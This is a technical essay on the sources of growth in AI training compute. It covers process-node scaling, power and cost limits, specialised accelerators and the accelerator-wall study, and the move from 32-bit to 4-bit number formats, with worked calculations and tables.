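Training a language model is closer to this case than generating text is. A developer trains on many sequences at once, so the chip uses each weight many times after reading it from memory. In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) timed the training of Meta's Llama 3 8B on eight AMD MI300X accelerators. Matrix multiplication took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes, which compute the model's output and the corrections to its weights. Attention, which relates each token to the others, took some of the remaining time and is also largely matrix arithmetic.

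The team did not use advanced software for combining operations, so a well-tuned run would have a larger compute-bound share. *CODA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such software works. Normally the chip writes the result of a matrix multiplication to memory, then reads it back to rescale it or add something to it. Their method does these small steps while the result is still on the chip, so it doesn't have to be written out and read back first. They also warn that moving data becomes a bigger problem as chips get faster at 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

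However, Davies and Sankaralingam apply the label "compute-bound" loosely, to any operation that uses more than 20% of the tensor cores' capacity. An operation near that threshold may be limited by something other than arithmetic, and would then gain much less than 14.5-fold from a new node. Based on the available measurements, 60 to 90% is a reasonable range for language-model training on one chip. The upper end requires well-tuned software.

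Large runs also lose time to communication between chips, which the formula leaves out. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) reports that this loss grows with the number of chips and with each hardware generation. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) models training on 1,024 GPUs, including the network. In that model, an optimiser redesigned the chip at each node from 12 nm to 1 nm within a fixed budget of area and power.

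In the paper's performance model, training time falls steeply at first and then levels off beyond 5 nm. Faster memory helps for one generation, and then the network limits training speed. Raising network bandwidth from 100 to 400 gigabytes a second at that point shortens training markedly. But the example is a language model with only 7 billion parameters, and each GPU processes only about 1,000 tokens per training step. Chips training a frontier model do more arithmetic between exchanges of data, so the gains from new nodes should last longer.

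The headline result combines peak speed and utilisation, which are separate factors in the product for training compute. The 3 nm chip has 14.5 times the peak speed but finishes the work only 2.9 times as fast, so its utilisation would be a fifth of the old value. In real training runs, however, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose slightly. Developers have kept their chips busy with faster memory, faster networks and better software. The relevant figure for the growth of peak FLOP/s is therefore the gain in arithmetic, s_c, which depends on power.

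### The power budget

Davies and Sankaralingam write that they hold clock speed constant when they scale a chip, but their worked example includes the 2.165-fold rise in clock speed. Their results for 7 and 5 nm also match the formula only if clock speed rises.

Their table lists a circuit's power at 3 nm as 0.43 times its power at 12 nm. This appears to assume an unchanged clock speed, because the table also implies a 53% saving from 16 to 7 nm, close to the saving of up to 55% that TSMC advertises at equal speed. With 6.7 times as many circuits, the chip would draw 6.7 × 0.43 = 2.9 times as much power. Raising the clock speed 2.165-fold as well would increase its power to 6.2 times the 12 nm level. A chip that drew 300 watts at 12 nm would need almost 1,900 watts at 3 nm, well above the 1,000 or so that a current accelerator draws.

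The table below applies the formula under three assumptions about power. In the 64% column, 10% of the time is latency-bound, as in the headline estimate, while in the 90% column all the remaining time is bandwidth-bound.

| Assumption, 12 nm to 3 nm | Gain in arithmetic | Chip power | Speedup, 64% compute-bound | Speedup, 90% compute-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More circuits, faster clock | 14.5× | 6.2× | 2.9× | 6.2× |
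| More circuits, same clock | 6.7× | 2.9× | 2.5× | 4.3× |
| Same power, same clock | 2.3× | 1× | 1.7× | 2.1× |

In the last row, the chip can run only about a third of its arithmetic circuits at a time. A designer could do better by running more of them at a lower voltage and a slower clock, so 2.3 is a cautious estimate. It is close to the 2.5 that Dally attributes to the manufacturing process, though Dally's figure covers the larger step from 28 nm to 5 nm.

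Kundu and colleagues make similar assumptions about power. In their model, each new node fits 1.8 times as many circuits into the same area but cuts the power per circuit only 1.3-fold, so three nodes raise a full chip's power 2.7-fold at the same clock frequency. Power already limits today's chips. In the Llama 3 runs that Kurzynski and colleagues timed, the largest single reason the accelerators fell short of their theoretical speed was that they ran below their maximum clock frequency.

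The middle row comes closest to what manufacturers have done. Clock speeds have changed little since the V100, while power per chip has risen from 400 watts for the A100 to 700 for the H100.

### What the transistors cost

Davies and Sankaralingam also estimate what each node does to manufacturing cost, taking 12 nm as 1.

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
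| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Cost per transistor falls by 38% from 12 to 7 nm, by 16% from 7 to 5 nm, and by only 4% from 5 to 3 nm, so a buyer who needs a fixed number of transistors saves little on the last step.

For a chip of fixed size, the price of the wafer matters more. If the same number of dies per wafer work on both nodes, an 800 mm² die costs 2.62 times as much at 3 nm as at 12 nm. In the headline case it is 2.9 times as fast, so performance per dollar of silicon is only 1.1 times as high. From 7 to 3 nm, headline performance rises 1.45-fold but the price rises 1.55-fold, so performance per dollar of silicon falls by about 6%. In the 90% compute-bound case with an unchanged clock, performance per dollar of silicon rises 1.6-fold from 12 to 3 nm (4.3/2.62).

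Performance per dollar is higher when we count the cost of the whole accelerator, not just the processor die. Suppose the die makes up a fifth of the accelerator's cost at 12 nm, and memory and everything else stay the same. The 3 nm version then costs 0.2 × 2.62 + 0.8 = 1.32 times as much, and the headline speedup gives 2.2 times the performance per dollar. More expensive transistors can therefore be worth buying when they get more performance out of the accelerator's other expensive parts.

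The cost figures are old. One of the table's two sources is Zafar's *Apple A13 & Beyond*, a news article from April 2019. It repeats estimates that the research firm IBS made before any 5 nm chip had shipped, including $12,500 per 5 nm wafer. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives later estimates of $10,000 per wafer at 7 nm and $16,000 at 5 nm. If the wafer price rose 1.6-fold and density rose only 1.5-fold, as it did in the Apple and Nvidia chips, a transistor became about 7% more expensive at 5 nm instead of 16% cheaper.

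More recent estimates agree. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, models the cost of a large AI die and finds that cost per transistor stays roughly flat through TSMC's N3E node and then rises, reaching about $11 per billion transistors at A16, compared with about $5.40 at N5. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures, which depend on assumed wafer prices and on how many of the dies work. If the estimate is right, new nodes will improve price-performance only through lower power, higher speed, or better use of the memory and other parts around the processor.

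### Galileo, a new design on the old node

The second half of *Defying Moore* keeps the node at 12 nm and changes the design. Davies and Sankaralingam simulate a chip called Galileo, a grid of small tiles that each contain a simple processor core, a unit for arithmetic on long rows of numbers, and a share of the on-chip memory. In a GPU, the arithmetic units request data and keep many tasks waiting in large register files to hide the delay. Galileo's compiler works out in advance which tiles will need which data, and each tile's core sends it there without a request. The chip can therefore reuse data more often and read from external memory less.

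One version, G7, was sized to have about the same peak speed as the 7 nm A100. A larger version, G5, was designed to compete with the 5 nm H100. The speedups below are geometric means over the MLPerf programs.

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area | 498 mm² | 840 mm² | 830 mm² | 840 mm² |
| Peak, trillion 16-bit operations a second | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
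| Power | 200 W | 250 W | 350 W | 350 W |
| Memory | 16 GB | 40 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Inference speed relative to the GPU | 2.5× | | 1.4× | |
| Training speed relative to the GPU | 2.2× | | 1.1× | |

Since G7 and the A100 have nearly the same peak, G7's advantage comes from keeping its arithmetic units busier. G5 could not match the H100's peak without exceeding the reticle limit, and its lead over the H100 in training shrinks to 10%. G5 is slower at training BERT because the H100 switches to 8-bit arithmetic. The paper notes that Galileo could also use 8-bit arithmetic on its old node.

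To be fair to the GPUs, they used Nvidia's published results and gave each GPU the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) at which it ran fastest. But they could not run Nvidia's code for BERT training on a single A100, so they estimated the training speed from inference. Their table lists the low-power versions of both GPUs, whereas the 700-watt H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second, 1.7 times G5's peak.

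Nobody has built Galileo. Its speeds come from a model that replays each program's operations, and its power and area come from estimation tools and from other circuits scaled to 12 nm. Real chips lose performance to congestion, manufacturing variation and immature software, and the paper lists software as a major obstacle for any new architecture.

The simulation also covers a single chip, with far less memory than a frontier run needs. G7's 16 GB would just hold the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving no room for the other data training requires. And a large run that already achieves 50% of its chips' peak cannot become 2.2 times as fast on a chip with almost the same peak, because that would require utilisation above 100%.

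*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites these results as evidence that better architecture now brings larger returns than better process nodes. But the two gains depend on each other. Davies and Sankaralingam estimate that specialised designs can halve the need for memory bandwidth. In the headline case, that would cut bandwidth-bound time from 0.26 to 0.13 before any change of node. The same move from 12 to 3 nm would then give a 4.1-fold speedup instead of 2.9-fold.

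## Bitcoin miners, video decoders and graphics chips: does specialisation run out?

The Galileo design made up for an old node once, in simulation. Chips with a longer history of specialisation can show whether designers can keep doing this. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) examined four kinds: Bitcoin miners, video decoders, graphics chips, and reprogrammable chips running neural networks. For the first three, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that better transistors accounted for nearly all the improvement. They concluded that specialised chips will reach a limit, which they called the accelerator wall, soon after transistors stop improving.

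### Dividing out the transistors

The method compares a chip's measured gain with the gain its hardware alone should have delivered. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the remainder the chip specialisation return:

chip specialisation return = measured gain / gain in physical potential

If a new chip is eight times as fast as its predecessor and has four times as many transistors of the same speed, the return is two. The physical potential comes from a model that the two researchers fitted to the datasheets of 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs. It works in three steps:

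1. If the manufacturer has not published a transistor count, they estimate it from the die area and the node. The fitted formula is 4.99 billion × (area / node²)^0.877, with area in square millimetres and the node in nanometres. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the area adds only 84% more transistors.
2. They work out how many of those transistors can run at once within the chip's power limit. In the model, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm has about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but an 800-watt limit cuts this to about 300 times.
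3. They adjust for faster and more efficient switching, using the Stillmaker and Baas equations and an industry forecast for 5 nm.

Everything the model does not explain counts as specialisation, including better software and algorithms. If power does not limit the chip, the return from specialisation for peak speed is the growth in operations per transistor per cycle.

### Bitcoin mining step by step

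Bitcoin miners compete to solve a puzzle based on SHA-256, a fixed function that turns any message into a 256-bit number. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) explains that a miner combines a block of transactions with a 32-bit number, applies SHA-256 twice, and checks whether the result falls within a required range. If it doesn't, the miner tries another number. The attempts are independent, so a chip can make many at once.

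Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured hashes per second per square millimetre, because mining machines differ in the number and size of their chips. They compared ASICs, chips built for a single task, from the end of 2012 to 2016. Over that time the chips moved from 130 nm to 16 nm and their speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Physical potential rose 307-fold, so the specialisation return was 510 / 307, or 1.7. On a log scale, transistors account for 92% of the gain and specialisation for 8%. The return did not rise in the last two years of that period.

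For a die of constant size, the transistor formula gives a 39-fold increase in density from 130 to 16 nm. The other factor of about eight would have to come mostly from faster switching. These are estimates, but the conclusion doesn't require them to be exact. If the model overstated the physical gain by a factor of two, the return would be 3.3 and transistors would still account for 81% of the improvement.

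This period was unusual, however. Early miners used cheap, outdated nodes, then moved to advanced ones when electricity became their main cost. They went from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, skipping several generations. A company that always uses the newest node has no generations to skip, so smaller transistors would contribute less to its gains over a similar period.

The choice of starting point matters even more. Measured from an ordinary processor instead of the first ASIC, the gain is about 600,000-fold. The move to ASICs contributed a factor of about 1,000, and later improvements in ASICs contributed about 600. If we attribute the whole factor of 1,000 to specialisation, specialisation's share of the total gain rises to about 57%. Specialisation helped Bitcoin mining greatly, but nearly all of the benefit came from one change that miners can't repeat.

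### Results for the other chips

The table gives gains in speed. Where the researchers report only the total and the return, the middle column is the total divided by the return.

| Application | Total gain | Due to transistors | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | 510× | 307× | 1.7× |
| Video-decoding ASICs | 64× | more than 64× | below 1 |
| Graphics, five game tests, 2011–2017 | 4.2–5.9× | 4.0–4.4× | 0.95–1.44× |
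| AlexNet on reprogrammable chips | 24× | at least 4× | up to 6× |
| VGG-16 on reprogrammable chips | 9× | at least 1.5× | up to 6× |

One of the best video decoders had about 36 times as many transistors as the first. Its return was below 1, which means its speed grew less than its hardware should have allowed.

For graphics, Fuchs and Wentzlaff also compared GPU families across 24 games. The 16 nm family had roughly the same return as a 65 nm family from years earlier. The first family on each new node tended to do worse than its predecessor, but later designs on the same node recovered the loss.

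Neural networks were the exception. VGG-16, like AlexNet, is an image-recognition network, and the chips were FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Some of the gain came from changing the calculation. One team used the Winograd transform, an algebraic method that applies a small image filter with fewer multiplications. But the data cover only four years and two nodes, and the return did not improve among the fastest designs.

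### Why the returns flatten

A calculation can be drawn as a graph, with points for operations and lines carrying each result to the next operation. For any circuit, the longest chain of dependent operations sets the minimum number of steps, and the widest stage sets how many units can usefully work at once. A designer can merge operations into one specialised circuit or, at the extreme, replace the whole calculation with a table of stored answers, though each extra input bit doubles the size of that table.

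In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that returns from specialisation flatten when a task has a fixed calculation, relies heavily on parallelism and has been studied for a long time. The same properties make a task suitable for a specialised chip. Bitcoin mining is a fixed calculation, so there is little to improve after the first good design. ASICBoost made miners about 20% better by sharing work between parts of the algorithm, but that gain was available only once.

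Parallelism can continue to provide gains, but it needs more transistors. The researchers simulated accelerators for 16 programs at nodes from 45 to 5 nm and found that speed gains came mainly from dividing the work among more units, while energy efficiency gains came mainly from smaller nodes. They therefore argue that specialised chips depend on the number of transistors available, even though engineers turned to these chips when transistor progress slowed.

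Specialisation also depends on the cost of transistors. A specialised circuit saves power but takes up chip area, and it may sit idle when a program doesn't need it. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) points out that this trade became affordable because transistors kept getting cheaper. If cost per transistor now stays flat or rises, as Bajarin estimates, the benefits of each additional circuit have to justify its full cost.

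### The projected limits and what miners did next

Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nm would be the last node. They drew two curves through the best existing chips and extended them to that node. On one curve, gains rise linearly with physical potential, and on the other they rise only with its logarithm. The table shows how much further each application could improve.

| Application | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
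|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Graphics | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin mining | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

The ranges for video decoding and Bitcoin are too wide to be much use as forecasts. The researchers thought the logarithmic curve generally fitted energy efficiency better. For Bitcoin, it gives a limit of 41 joules per trillion hashes, while the linear curve gives 12.

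We can compare these limits with later mining machines. The dates and most of the efficiencies below come from the data company Glassnode. The nodes come from D-Central, which sells mining hardware, and the S21's efficiency comes from *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

| Antminer model | Released | Node | Joules per trillion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S9 | June 2016 | 16 nm | 98 |
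| S19 Pro | May 2020 | 7 nm | 29.5 |
| S21 | by 2024 | 5 nm | 17.5 |
| S21 XP | December 2024 | 3 nm | 13.5 |

The 7 nm S19 Pro beat the 41-joule limit just over a year after the paper appeared, so the logarithmic curve was too pessimistic. The S21 stayed within the linear limit for 5 nm.

These machines still support the main argument about transistors. From the S9 to the S21 XP, efficiency improved 7.3-fold. If the step from 7 to 5 nm cut power by 30% and the other steps saved what TSMC advertises, the nodes alone would explain a 4.5-fold gain, leaving a 1.6-fold gain for everything else. Other sources put the S9 at about 80 joules per terahash, which would reduce the 1.6 to 1.3.

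Progress also slowed once miners had caught up with the newest nodes. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) found that the efficiency of the best hardware had doubled about every 10 months. Efficiency then doubled about every 34 months between the S9 and the S23 Hyd of January 2026, which Glassnode lists at 9.5 joules per terahash. The first Bitcoin ASIC, from 2013, used 1,200 joules per terahash, according to TheEnergyMag's *The Hidden Message of Bitmain’s S23 Rollout* (2025), so efficiency improved more in the roughly three years before the S9 than in the nine and a half years after it.

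### Nvidia's account

Dally, Turakhia and Han are more optimistic about specialisation. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (2020), they argue that engineers usually have to redesign the algorithm along with the chip. Their example is Darwin, an accelerator that assembles genomes. It first filters possible matches between DNA sequences, then aligns the promising ones letter by letter. Existing software spent most of its time on filtering, which depends on memory speed.

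Darwin's circuits made alignment 150,000 times as fast, but with the original algorithm the whole program would have sped up only four- or fivefold, because filtering would have limited it. Darwin's designers therefore cut the time spent on filtering 200-fold and passed 560 times as many candidates to the aligner. The whole program ran more than 200 times as fast. This gain did not require a new node, since Darwin uses a 40 nm process, three nodes behind the 14 nm processor it was compared with.

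Even in this case, most of the alignment speedup came from parallelism. Specialised operations contributed a factor of 37, while parallel units contributed a factor of 4,034, which is 70% of the total on a log scale. The alignment circuits and their memory fit in less than 90 mm² at 40 nm. Another tenfold gain from parallelism would need much more silicon or a denser node.

The two accounts also agree that matrix multiplication in a fixed number format has little overhead left to remove. Dally and colleagues estimate that a chip that only multiplied matrices could use at most 23% less energy than the V100's 16-bit matrix instruction, unless it had better arithmetic circuits.

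From Nvidia's K20X to its H100, peak speed per square millimetre rose about 690-fold. Density and clock speed together rose 18.5-fold, which leaves a specialisation return of 37. That is 55% of the gain on a log scale, compared with 8% for Bitcoin ASICs.

Much of this difference comes from the calculations the chips perform. Shorter numbers and sparsity account for a factor of eight in Nvidia's return, and the remaining factor of 4.6 comes mainly from tensor cores. Neural networks tolerate shorter numbers and sparsity, within limits, but a Bitcoin miner can't use either because rounding or skipping part of a hash gives the wrong answer.

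The two series also start at different stages of specialisation. The K20X had no circuits designed for neural networks, so Nvidia's series includes the initial move to specialised hardware. The 510-fold Bitcoin series starts after mining had already moved to specialised chips. A fairer comparison would start Nvidia's series with the V100, its first chip with tensor cores, or a later chip.

### Evidence since 2019

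Nvidia's next chips suggest that returns from specialisation had not flattened by 2022. From the A100 to the H100, peak speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic rose about 3.2-fold. Dividing that by the gains in density and clock speed leaves a return of about 1.6, none of it from a change of number format. That is nearly as much in one generation as Bitcoin ASICs gained in four years. But the H100 also draws more power, so performance per watt improved only 1.8-fold, and some of that came from the new node.

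Software has also produced large gains on unchanged chips. The investment firm Wing reports in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on the same language model between February and May 2026. This 19-fold gain is specialisation by Fuchs and Wentzlaff's definition, but it mainly shows how poorly the original software used the chip. It also concerns inference. Large training runs have much less to gain from better software because their utilisation is already fairly high.

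Specialised AI chips still depend on the node. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) describes a program that designs a chip for running language models and reoptimises it at each of seven nodes. Its fitted trends imply that the 3 nm version is about 19 times as fast as the 28 nm version but draws 7.5 times as much power. Performance per watt therefore rises only 2.6-fold, close to the 2.5-fold gain that Dally attributes to process improvements from 28 to 5 nm. The chips are simulated, so the result partly reflects the model's scaling assumptions.

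Wentzlaff has since returned to the question in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026), which models accelerators over eight future nodes, ending at one called A1.8. Because transistors now shrink slowly, designers who want gains like those of the past must use more silicon. To sustain such gains from 3 nm to A1.8, chip area would have to grow at least 78-fold, raising manufacturing cost at least 117-fold. An 800 mm² die would grow to about 63,000 mm², most of the area of a standard 300 mm wafer.

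The 2019 paper treated power as a major limit on large chips. In the newer model, stacking a limited number of silicon layers provides more area and liquid cooling can keep all of it running, so the limit becomes the amount of silicon and its cost. Yu and Wentzlaff suggest making accelerators slightly more general so that several tasks can share the same circuits. This supports the claim that specialisation depends on transistor budgets, but it also means that manufacturers who can afford more silicon could keep improving chips after transistors stop shrinking.

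### What remains untested for AI chips

None of these studies measures the specialisation return across several generations of chips that train large language models. The neural-network data from 2019 cover image recognition on FPGAs. *Hardware Acceleration of LLMs* (2024) converts the results of many language-model accelerators to a common 16 nm node, but it compares different designs rather than following one kind of chip over time. It also warns that accelerators that differ in so many respects are not easy to compare.

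Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model would need new data before anyone could use it for this purpose. Its transistor formula gives 3.7 billion transistors for the K20X's chip and 106 billion for the H100, while the real counts are 7.1 and 80 billion. The formula therefore gives a 29-fold increase instead of the actual 11-fold, partly because it treats node names as real lengths. The power formula errs in the other direction, implying that at 700 watts at most about a fifth of the H100's transistors could run at the chip's actual clock speed.

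A proper test of whether matrix hardware is approaching the accelerator wall would measure how fast every generation since the V100 trains the same network in the same number format, and compare those speeds with published transistor counts. Repeating the measurements with the format and network changed to suit each chip would show how far such changes can postpone the wall.

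## From 32-bit to 4-bit numbers

Using shorter numbers is the clearest example of compute growth that does not require smaller transistors. Dally credits it with a factor of 16 in Nvidia's thousandfold gain, more than any other change. But a number cannot be shorter than one bit, and shorter numbers help training only if models still learn well with them.

### What a shorter number saves

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent sets a power of two, and the significand holds the digits. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², with a significand of 1.625 and an exponent of 2. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give greater precision.

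To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significands, so the work grows with the square of the bits only for the significand. A multiplier for n significant bits needs n² one-bit products, and its area grows roughly in proportion to n². The resources needed to store and move a number grow only in proportion to its total bits.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significant bits | One-bit products |
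|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 576 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 121 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The significant bits include a leading 1 that the formats do not store. Names such as E4M3 give the number of exponent bits (4) and stored significand bits (3).

Real circuits follow the square rule only loosely. *Customizing Number Representation and Precision* (2022) compares multipliers on a 28 nm process. A 32-bit integer multiplier, which multiplies all 32 bits, is 48% larger than a 32-bit floating-point one, which multiplies only 24. The square rule predicts 78%. For 64-bit numbers the difference is 37%, while the rule predicts 46%. Part of the shortfall comes from the extra circuits that a floating-point multiplier needs for exponents and rounding.

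Chips gain even less than their multipliers do. Halving the bits usually only doubles a chip's speed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. One reason is that chips also have to add the products. In the 28 nm comparison, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication used only 1.4 times as much energy as an addition. Tensor cores multiply short numbers but add up the products in higher precision, according to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), so the additions don't shrink as much as the multiplications.

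Data movement also affects speed. TF32 and FP16 both have 11 significant bits, so they need multipliers of the same size, yet the H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second in FP16 and only 495 trillion in TF32. The factor of two is probably because a TF32 number takes up 32 bits in memory, twice as many as an FP16 number, although the arithmetic uses only 19 of them.

Speed comparisons between number formats often include the effects of other improvements. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that chips were on average about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits explains a factor of two, and the rest comes mainly from matrix instructions and designs that fetch and store less data.

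Nvidia's B300 exceeds the doubling rule, running about three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. The B200, from the same family, is only twice as fast. The extra gain comes from how Nvidia divided up the B300's silicon, so not every halving of bit width will bring it.

### A block of numbers in four bits

Four bits have only 16 possible patterns. In E2M1, the 4-bit format that Nvidia's chips use, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the rest are their negatives and zero. The numbers in a neural network rarely fit this range, so the chip stores them in blocks that share a scale. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, give the general rule, which for E2M1 is:

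scale = largest magnitude in the block / 6

stored value = number / scale, rounded to the nearest E2M1 value

Multiplying the stored value by the scale approximately recovers the original number. For example, the scale for a block containing 9, −3.3, 1.2 and 0.3 is 9 / 6 = 1.5.

| Original | Divided by 1.5 | Stored | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| −3.3 | −2.2 | −2 | −3 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
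| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The largest number is preserved exactly, and the smallest becomes zero. Nvidia's NVFP4 format works this way, using an 8-bit floating-point scale for each block of 16 numbers and one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. An older industry format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, it would round the scale up from 1.5 to 2, and the decoded values would be 8, −3, 1 and 0, so even the largest number would be off by 11%.

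The scales also take up space. NVFP4 shares an 8-bit scale among 16 numbers, which adds half a bit to each, so it uses 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4 uses 4.25.

Outliers cause the most trouble. If the first number were 90 instead of 9, the scale would be 15 and the other three numbers would all round to zero. Nvidia's training method therefore includes a random Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the numbers in a group with random signs to spread an outlier over the whole group. Applying the same transform to both matrices doesn't change their product, apart from rounding error.

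Rounding can also push results in one direction. All numbers between 1.75 and 2.5 round to 2, but the interval's midpoint is 2.125, so numbers spread evenly across it lose 0.125 on average. Zhao and colleagues call this shrinkage bias and show that it compounds from layer to layer. They propose evenly spaced 4-bit values, which avoid it.

Nvidia uses stochastic rounding for gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights. A value of 2.2 lies a fifth of the way from 2 to 3, so the chip rounds it up to 3 with 20% probability and down to 2 otherwise. Individual results are less accurate than with rounding to the nearest number, but the average is right.

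### Does training still work?

Eight-bit training is already routine. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its V3 model in 2024, and Nvidia described FP8 training as widely adopted in 2025. It is still unclear how well models train in four bits.

The usual test of a shorter number format is to train the same model twice, once in that format and once in a longer one, and compare the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The 4-bit loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit loss for most of the run. The gap widened as the learning rate (the size of each correction) fell, and the 4-bit loss ended slightly more than 1.5% higher.

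Benchmark scores changed little. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better on average at mathematics but about three points worse at coding, which Nvidia suspects is partly noise. Switching to 16-bit numbers for the last phase of training reduced the loss gap.

The name "4-bit training" overstates how much of this method uses 4-bit numbers. Only the large matrix multiplications in the linear layers used FP4, and Nvidia kept 16% of those layers in BF16. Attention stayed in 16 or 32 bits, and the master copy of the weights stayed in 32 bits. When Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

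These exceptions reduce the speedup. Suppose FP4 is four times as fast as BF16, as on Nvidia's GB200, and the linear layers are equal in size and account for all the training time. With 16% of them in BF16, the run takes 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 times as long as a run entirely in BF16, so it is 2.7 times as fast. A run entirely in FP8 would be twice as fast as one in BF16, so moving from FP8 to FP4 speeds up training by a factor of only 1.35. Nvidia found that training also stayed stable with fewer than half as many blocks of layers in BF16, which would raise that factor to about 1.7.

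The measures that keep training stable also slow it down. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) removed the Hadamard transform and the BF16 layers at the end of the network, and the main body of the model processed 21% more tokens a second. To train without these measures, they gave the block scales a wider range. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on nearly 190 billion tokens ended with a lower loss than one trained with Nvidia's method. No current chip supports their scale format directly, so they emulated it in software.

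#### The largest 4-bit run

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, which trained a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The model uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia estimated in 2025 that frontier training runs took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so this run was below the frontier.

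Training such a model a second time in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia instead took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16, and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% above the loss of these copies.

The gap is smaller than in the 12-billion-parameter run, but the test is also easier to pass, because the copies started from weights trained in four bits and then trained in BF16 for less than 0.4% of the full run. If 4-bit training had done damage that takes longer to repair, this comparison would not show it. For the copies taken at 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap was still slightly larger at the end than at the beginning.

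The run also diverged twice. A different attempt to save bits caused the first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens. Nvidia had begun adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. BF16 has so few significant bits that 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and small contributions to a large sum are lost in the same way. Going back to FP32 restored stable training.

The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia did not find its cause. Switching to BF16 did not stop it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not keeping it going. The earlier 4-bit training could still have caused it, because that training had produced the weights. The team went back to an earlier copy of the model, began lowering the learning rate sooner, and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

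Running a trained model in four bits is easier than training one in four bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a model solved 52.2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified in both 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) formats. Its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, fell from 24.4% in BF16 to 22.1% in NVFP4.

#### Complete comparisons with 16-bit training

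With smaller models, researchers can do a full BF16 run for comparison. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds a correction for outliers to the usual method. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also uses 4-bit numbers in attention and the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten 4-bit methods on one model. The table also includes the largest model Zhao and colleagues trained, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

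| Study | Parameters | Tokens | 4-bit method | Loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | NVFP4 baseline | 0.94% |
| | | | with outlier correction | 0.59% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | attention and optimiser included | 0.84% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion* | 8 billion | 160 billion | MXFP4 with stochastic rounding | 6.53% |
| | | | Nvidia's NVFP4 | 1.34% |
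| | | | Nvidia's NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 0.87% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 124 billion | | E2M1 | 1.73% |
| | | | evenly spaced values | 1.39% |

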